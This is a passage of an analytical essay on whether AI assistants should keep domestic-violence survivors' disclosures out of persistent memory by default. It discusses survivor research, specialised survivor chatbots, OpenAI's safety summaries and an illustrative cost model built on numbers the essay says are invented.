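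Some survivors disguise a record rather than leave a gap. An advocate at a shelter in Kansas City said that some save hotline numbers under names such as "Pizza" or "Chinese food", according to The Regulatory Review's *FCC’s New Rule Protects Domestic Violence Survivors’ Cell Phone Access* (2024). A woman could do the same with an assistant by calling the move "the conference" in every chat. Memory would still be useful to her, and a casual reader would see only a work trip. But the disguise would fail if she ever explained it, or if another note gave the conference the same address as her sister's flat. The models in the MemJoin tests could make that kind of connection, and her husband might recognise the address himself.

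## What survivors gain and lose when the assistant forgets

If an assistant doesn't store a woman's plan to leave her abusive husband, he can't find it in the assistant's memory, but the assistant can't use it to help her later either. She has to explain her situation again in each conversation. She may miss the continuity the next evening, when she wants to continue her packing list, or months later, when she asks about something that seems unrelated to the violence.

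### Explaining the abuse again

Most of the evidence on retelling is about human services. The British charity SafeLives (2023) reported that poor communication between agencies led survivors to repeat their stories, and that this re-traumatised many of them and encouraged them to disengage from services. *Trauma-and-Violence-Informed Care for Victim-Survivors of Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence*, a synthesis of qualitative research with service providers, found that providers in nine studies stressed continuity of care. They wanted survivors to have a single point of access and saw benefits in survivors meeting the same person each time.

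Survivors may be less anxious about telling an assistant than about telling a person. In *Living through disclosure*, survivors of sexual assault found it a burden both to repeat their account to nurses and to worry beforehand about how the nurses would react. One participant feared being told that it hadn't really happened. But if the assistant forgets, a woman whose husband has choked her still has to find words for it each time, and type them before he comes back into the room.

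In *From needs assessment to usability testing*, Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 female survivors in Austria, Finland, France, Germany and Spain during the development of AinoAid, a chatbot that gives information on domestic violence. The women found it reassuring that a chatbot can't judge. Some wanted to save their conversations and share them with a professional later, so that they wouldn't have to explain everything twice. But interviewees also wanted the chatbot to leave no digital traces. A product can satisfy both wishes only if it lets each woman decide what to keep.

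The researchers also surveyed 669 members of a German online panel about AinoAid. Some wanted it to take account of what they had already told it. They were complaining about forgetting within a conversation, so this doesn't show that they wanted the chatbot to remember them in later ones. Only 115 said that domestic violence had affected them personally. Thirty-five had used another chatbot to deal with the subject, most often ChatGPT, so people already bring some questions about domestic violence to general assistants.

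### A record of incidents and a plan

A survivor may also want a record. For *Ethical Implications of AI‐Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support*, Mielismäki and Husso (2025) interviewed five survivors and 20 professionals in domestic violence or criminal justice in Finland. The professionals worried that if someone talked only to chatbots, nobody would connect the separate conversations and see that the violence kept happening. By contrast, one survivor said that a church deacon was the only person she would have dared to talk to, because the authorities document everything and might take her children away.

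Anne Wintemute, chief executive of Aimee Says, a company that sells a documentation tool to survivors, argues for keeping records because chronic stress makes it hard to recall the dates and exact words that courts expect. In *The Second Brain*, she advises survivors to write down who did what, when and where, after making sure that nobody is monitoring the device. She has a commercial interest in this advice, but a note written the same evening will usually contain details that a survivor could not supply a year later.

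An assistant's general memory is a poor place to keep a record of abuse, because the system may reword it and an abuser with access to the survivor's phone can erase it. A woman who needs evidence is better off with a dated document stored where he can't reach it, so she loses less from a default exclusion than it first appears. Records in dedicated apps also need a backup. *DocuSAFE Documentation & Evidence Collection App*, a page from the US network NNEDV about its own app for logging abuse, urges users to move their data out of the app immediately and warns that NNEDV can't retrieve it for them.

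Continuity matters more for a plan. The woman might ask about documents one evening, her daughter's school a week later and the joint bank account after that. With the earlier steps in its input, an assistant could point out that she hasn't yet copied the birth certificates. She could get the same help without memory by going back to one long conversation, because the model receives the earlier messages each time. But she would have to keep that conversation, and her husband could open it. If she deletes her chats every night, she loses the record of her earlier steps, and memory can't replace it under a default exclusion. Survivors who delete their chats therefore lose the most continuity, though the exclusion also protects them best.

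### A later question about the marriage

Suppose the woman doesn't leave on the 14th. Her husband has apologised, and three weeks later she asks the assistant, "How can I repair my marriage?"

Without the earlier disclosure, the assistant will probably give advice that suits most couples. It might suggest a weekend away together, which would leave her alone with a man who has choked her, and an honest talk about what has been worrying her, in which she could mention her sister's flat.

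If the assistant could see the disclosure, it could first ask whether he has hurt her again and whether she can talk freely. It could encourage her to speak to a domestic violence advocate on her own, and leave out any step that involves telling him what she had planned. She might still decide to stay, but with advice that took the danger into account.

Selective forgetting could lead to worse advice than no memory at all. Suppose the assistant had saved that a survivor's husband loves a remote fishing lake and that their anniversary is in May, but not that he is violent. It might then recommend an anniversary trip to the lake, because the filter had left only pleasant or neutral facts about the marriage.

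An assistant that remembers the choking may still give bad advice, since Tabassum and colleagues often found damaging guidance in chatbot responses. Memory could also endanger her if the husband types the same question on her phone, because a reply that mentioned the choking would tell him that she had disclosed it.

A developer could recover part of the benefit without storing anything by having the assistant ask anyone who wants help with a marriage whether they are ever afraid of their partner. This would work for some survivors, but others would answer no. One survivor told Mielismäki and Husso that victims are very good at not seeing how big the problem is, especially early on. Some of the women whom Vogt and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot to remind survivors, after a breakup, why they had ended the relationship. It can do that only if it has kept the reasons or the survivor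 supplies them again.

### What chatbots for survivors keep

Several organisations have built chatbots specifically for survivors, and most of these products discard the conversation unless the user does something to keep it.

Sophia, launched in December 2021 by the lawyer Rhiana Spring and her organisation Spring ACT, keeps evidence separate from conversations. The European Investment Bank, which gave Sophia a prize in 2023, describes an encrypted "digital safe" for evidence such as photos of bruises and screenshots of threats. The user opens the safe with an image in which Sophia has hidden the password, so she doesn't have to write it down where her partner might find it. When she closes the chat window, a decoy website should replace the page. She can also reach Sophia through WhatsApp, Telegram or Viber, but those apps may keep their own copy of the conversation.

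Hope Chat, from the American website DomesticShelters.org, doesn't let users save conversations, its national director told Nonprofit Quarterly. *Hope Chat AI, Coming Soon*, the website's announcement before the launch, said that a partner could see past conversations only if the survivor left the window open, and that the organisation would use conversations to train the chatbot. So the user can't return to what she wrote, though the organisation may still have a copy.

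Aimee, the chatbot from Wintemute's company, comes closest to excluding disclosures by default and letting users opt in to storage. In a January 2026 podcast interview with Kate Anthony, Wintemute said that the free chat is anonymous and disappears when the user closes the window. A user who wants anything stored must create an account. The software then picks out incidents as she talks, puts them on a timeline and labels them by tactic, such as blame-shifting or blocking an exit. She can correct each entry and later export those she needs for a protection order or a meeting with a lawyer.

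| Chatbot | What happens when she closes the chat | What she can keep | What she has to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | A decoy website replaces the page | Photos, screenshots and other evidence | Put them in the digital safe |
| Hope Chat | She can't return to the conversation | Nothing | Not possible |
| Aimee | The anonymous chat disappears | Conversations, documents and a timeline of incidents | Create an account |

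These choices match older advice to human advocates. NNEDV (2019) told organisations that chat with survivors online to switch off any option to save or copy messages, since hotlines don't record calls either. *Designing Chatbots to Support Victims and Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (2024), based on interviews with experts from charities, law enforcement and other services, stresses the need for a safe and confidential space. It also identifies situations where it doesn't recommend AI systems such as ChatGPT.

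This is reasonable evidence that people who know the field regard forgetting as the safer default. But their products lose little by forgetting. A woman who opens Sophia already knows that she is going to talk about abuse, whereas she may use ChatGPT mainly for recipes and want it to remember that she is vegetarian. A specialised service can also expose her in a way that having ChatGPT on her phone does not, because a husband who sees an Aimee account can easily tell what it is for.

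Wintemute's interview also points to a drawback of opting in late. She warned that someone who subscribes tonight will struggle to produce a robust record for a lawyer tomorrow, because the information builds up over time. She saw this accumulation as an advantage over hotlines, where a caller doesn't get the same person twice. A survivor who first learns about an assistant's opt-in after two months of conversations would face a similar delay, and if she had deleted those conversations, she would have to reconstruct them herself.

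### Short-lived notes about danger

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 14, introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. These notes are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses for convenience, and a model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and doesn't intend them for personalisation or long-term memory.

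The notes are meant to help ChatGPT handle requests that look harmless on their own. Suppose someone writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday starts a new chat to ask when the staff car park empties. The question seems ordinary unless the model has the first conversation or a note about it. With the note, ChatGPT can decline to give details or try to calm the situation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the system should create a note and how long the model should consider it.

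In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the wider set of updates improved the rate by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests internally on difficult cases it had designed, and its announcement doesn't include the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

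OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that a system can keep this kind of information without bringing it into unrelated conversations.

The announcement covers users who may harm themselves or someone else, but not users threatened by someone else. The areas it mentions for possible expansion are biology and cybersecurity.

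#### Could such notes help someone with a violent partner?

A similar note could improve the answer to the question about repairing the marriage. If it recorded only that the user had described serious violence by her partner, the model could avoid suggesting a weekend alone with him without having the flat or the date in its input.

That division works because the facts that make advice safer differ from the facts that would help her husband find her. The assistant needs to take the choking into account, but it can give sensible advice about the marriage without knowing about the flat. Under the companies' rules on sensitive subjects, the assistant could instead save the detail about the flat and leave out the violence.

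The person reading the assistant's reply may be the abuser. ChatGPT can openly encourage a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts to get help, because the user is the one who needs it. But if a survivor's husband asks how to repair the marriage and the assistant gives him the number of a domestic violence hotline, he may guess that she disclosed abuse. A saved note about the abuse would therefore have to change the advice without revealing the disclosure. One way is to ask every user who asks about a troubled marriage the same question about safety, and use the note only to decide what to leave out.

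Accuracy would matter more here than an average score of 4.34 can show, because a note that confused who had choked whom could lead the model to treat the survivor as the abuser and refuse to help her plan. A time limit of a few weeks might keep the note through the days around an attempt to leave, but coercive control can go on for years.

She would also need to know that the note existed. The announcement doesn't explain whether users can read or delete safety summaries. Hiding them from the memory page would keep her husband from seeing them, but then she couldn't check what they contained. A woman who switched memory off because of her husband could reasonably feel misled if ChatGPT still kept a note about him for safety reasons.

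### The argument for default exclusion

Supporters of a default exclusion can put the argument in four premises and a conclusion:

1. If an abusive partner finds a disclosure in memory, the harm can be grave and irreversible.
2. Few users change default settings, so the default settles what happens to most survivors.
3. Having to explain the abuse again is a smaller harm.
4. A survivor who wants the assistant to remember can opt in.

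Therefore, an assistant should leave disclosures of abuse out of memory unless the user chooses otherwise.

Nobody seriously disputes that a remembered disclosure can do grave harm. A husband who learns the date and the address can stop his wife from leaving or follow her. Critics can question how often the memory would be what exposed her plan, since he can often read the same facts in the chat history. They can also argue that forgetting may do irreversible harm. If an assistant that has forgotten the abuse advises her to have an honest talk with her husband, and she mentions the flat, he learns as much as he would have from the memory page.

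The premise that people tend to keep default settings has good support in other areas. Economists have found, for instance, that many employees stay in a workplace pension if their employer enrols them automatically but never join if they have to sign up. There seems to be no such evidence for AI assistants' memory settings. A survivor also has a stronger reason to change a memory setting than most employees have to think about a pension, though she may have less time and privacy to do it.

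Even if few people change defaults, that supports exclusion less than it seems to. If inertia stops a woman at risk from turning memory off, it would also stop a safe woman from turning it on. If only one in ten users ever changes the setting, the opt-in is a real choice for only one in ten. Supporters who cite inertia as a reason for exclusion also have to account for it when they offer the opt-in as a remedy.

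The objection about retelling is that it may burden survivors with much more than a few minutes of typing. A survivor who finds it too painful to start again may stop asking for help, as SafeLives reported of people who had to repeat their stories to different agencies. Retelling also affects many more people than the danger does. Vogt and colleagues cite an EU survey in which 17.7% of women had experienced physical violence or threats, or sexual violence, by an intimate partner at some point in their lives. That includes women whose violent relationships ended decades ago. A small burden on all of them, every time they return to the subject, could add up to a great deal.

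Supporters can answer that adding up small burdens misses the point, because a woman can recover from having to explain herself ten times but may not recover if her husband finds her. The disagreement is as much about ethics as about numbers. Someone who thinks that no amount of inconvenience can outweigh a life will accept the exclusion even if the danger is rare, but most safety rules don't go that far. A developer that applied this view consistently would have to remove persistent memory altogether, since almost any stored fact could endanger someone.

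The opt-in also has practical faults, because her husband can see it and switch it on himself. A switch labelled "Remember what I say about abuse" would itself be close to a disclosure. A broad setting like Claude's is less precise, but she could explain it innocently, for example by saying she wanted the assistant to remember an allergy. A developer therefore has to accept somewhat less specific consent to avoid exposing her.

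### Deciding on a survivor's behalf

Some survivors may object that a developer is deciding what is good for them. A woman whose abusive partner controlled whom she saw and what she spent now has a company deciding which parts of her life an assistant may remember. One survivor told Mielismäki and Husso how others had hushed her up and assured her that everything would be all right. To someone with that experience, an assistant that remembers her taste in films but never the violence might seem to treat the violence as something she shouldn't mention.

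Leaving disclosures of abuse out of memory by default makes a decision for the survivor. The usual reply is that a company has to choose some default, and that saving everything also decides for her, in a way she may discover only when her husband reads what was saved. An exclusion she can lift also restricts her less than a permanent one. But this reply depends on her knowing that the exclusion exists. If nobody tells her, she may rely on the assistant's advice about her marriage because she wrongly believes it remembers the danger.

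A notice would solve this for a woman who is alone, but her husband could also see it. A developer could instead explain the rule to all users when they first open the app, before they have disclosed anything. Many would skip the explanation, but it would reveal nothing about the person who received it.

Survivors who have left and now live safely have the strongest complaint about this default. Suppose a woman ended a violent marriage four years ago, lives alone and has changed all her accounts. She uses an assistant to prepare for therapy, answer messages about the children and think through a new relationship. The violence is relevant to all of these, and nobody else can open her phone. Keeping it out of memory makes the assistant less helpful to her every week, with almost no benefit.

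A developer can't safely give a woman who has left her abuser a different default, because the system would have to determine that she was safe, and it could easily be wrong. Her former husband may still have a tablet signed in to an old account, and she can judge that risk better than the software can. She also has the time and privacy to change a setting, which a woman living with her abuser may not have. Users who would need to opt in can therefore do so more safely than users who would need to opt out, which is a better reason for excluding disclosures by default than the general claim that few people change defaults.

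### Comparing the costs for two users

For any one user, leaving disclosures out of memory is the better choice if

pH > nr + aB

Here p is the probability, over some period, that a partner learns something from the assistant's memory that he would not otherwise have learned, and H is the harm if he does. On the other side, n is the number of times the survivor has to explain her situation again, and r is the burden of each explanation. The probability that forgetting leads to dangerous advice that she follows is a, and B is the resulting harm.

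Nobody has measured most of these quantities. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the comparison works, with the burden of one retelling set at 1.

| | Lives with her abusive husband and deletes her chats | Left four years ago and lives alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that memory exposes her (p) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Harm from exposure (H) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times she has to explain again (n) | 12 | 30 |
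| Cost of each retelling (r) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of following dangerous advice (a) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harm from that advice (B) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected cost if the assistant remembers (pH) | 500 | 1 |
| Expected cost if it forgets (nr + aB) | 112 | 35 |

With these numbers, the first woman is better off by 388 if the assistant forgets, and the second is better off by 34 if it remembers. They should have different settings, but a developer has to choose one default for both.

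Let s be the share of affected users who are like the first woman. Let u be the share of them who would turn memory off if it were on by default, and v the share of users like the second woman who would turn it on if it were off. Default exclusion then does less harm overall if

s(1 − u) × 388 > (1 − s)(1 − v) × 34

If both groups are equally likely to change the setting (u = v), the two terms cancel, and exclusion is better whenever more than about 8% of affected users are like the first woman, however many people change the setting. If only 10% of the women at risk would change it but half of the women who are safe would, the threshold falls to about 5%.

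The result depends on whether the first woman deletes her chats. If she deletes nothing, her husband could learn most of the same information from the transcripts, so the extra danger from memory might fall from 5% to 0.5%. The expected loss from remembering would then drop to 50, below the 112 for forgetting, so she would be better off with memory on. If the assistant could keep a bare note about the violence and use it without revealing it, the risk of dangerous advice might almost disappear. The expected loss from forgetting the rest would then be about 12, and excluding her plan would again be the better choice.

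The formula also holds only if the exclusion works. If a filter removed the mention of choking from memory but left the flat and the date, her husband would still have everything he needed, and her expected loss from that would still be 500. She would also bear most of the 112, because the assistant would no longer have the fact that made its advice safe. Her total expected loss would be close to 612, which is worse than if the developer had excluded nothing.
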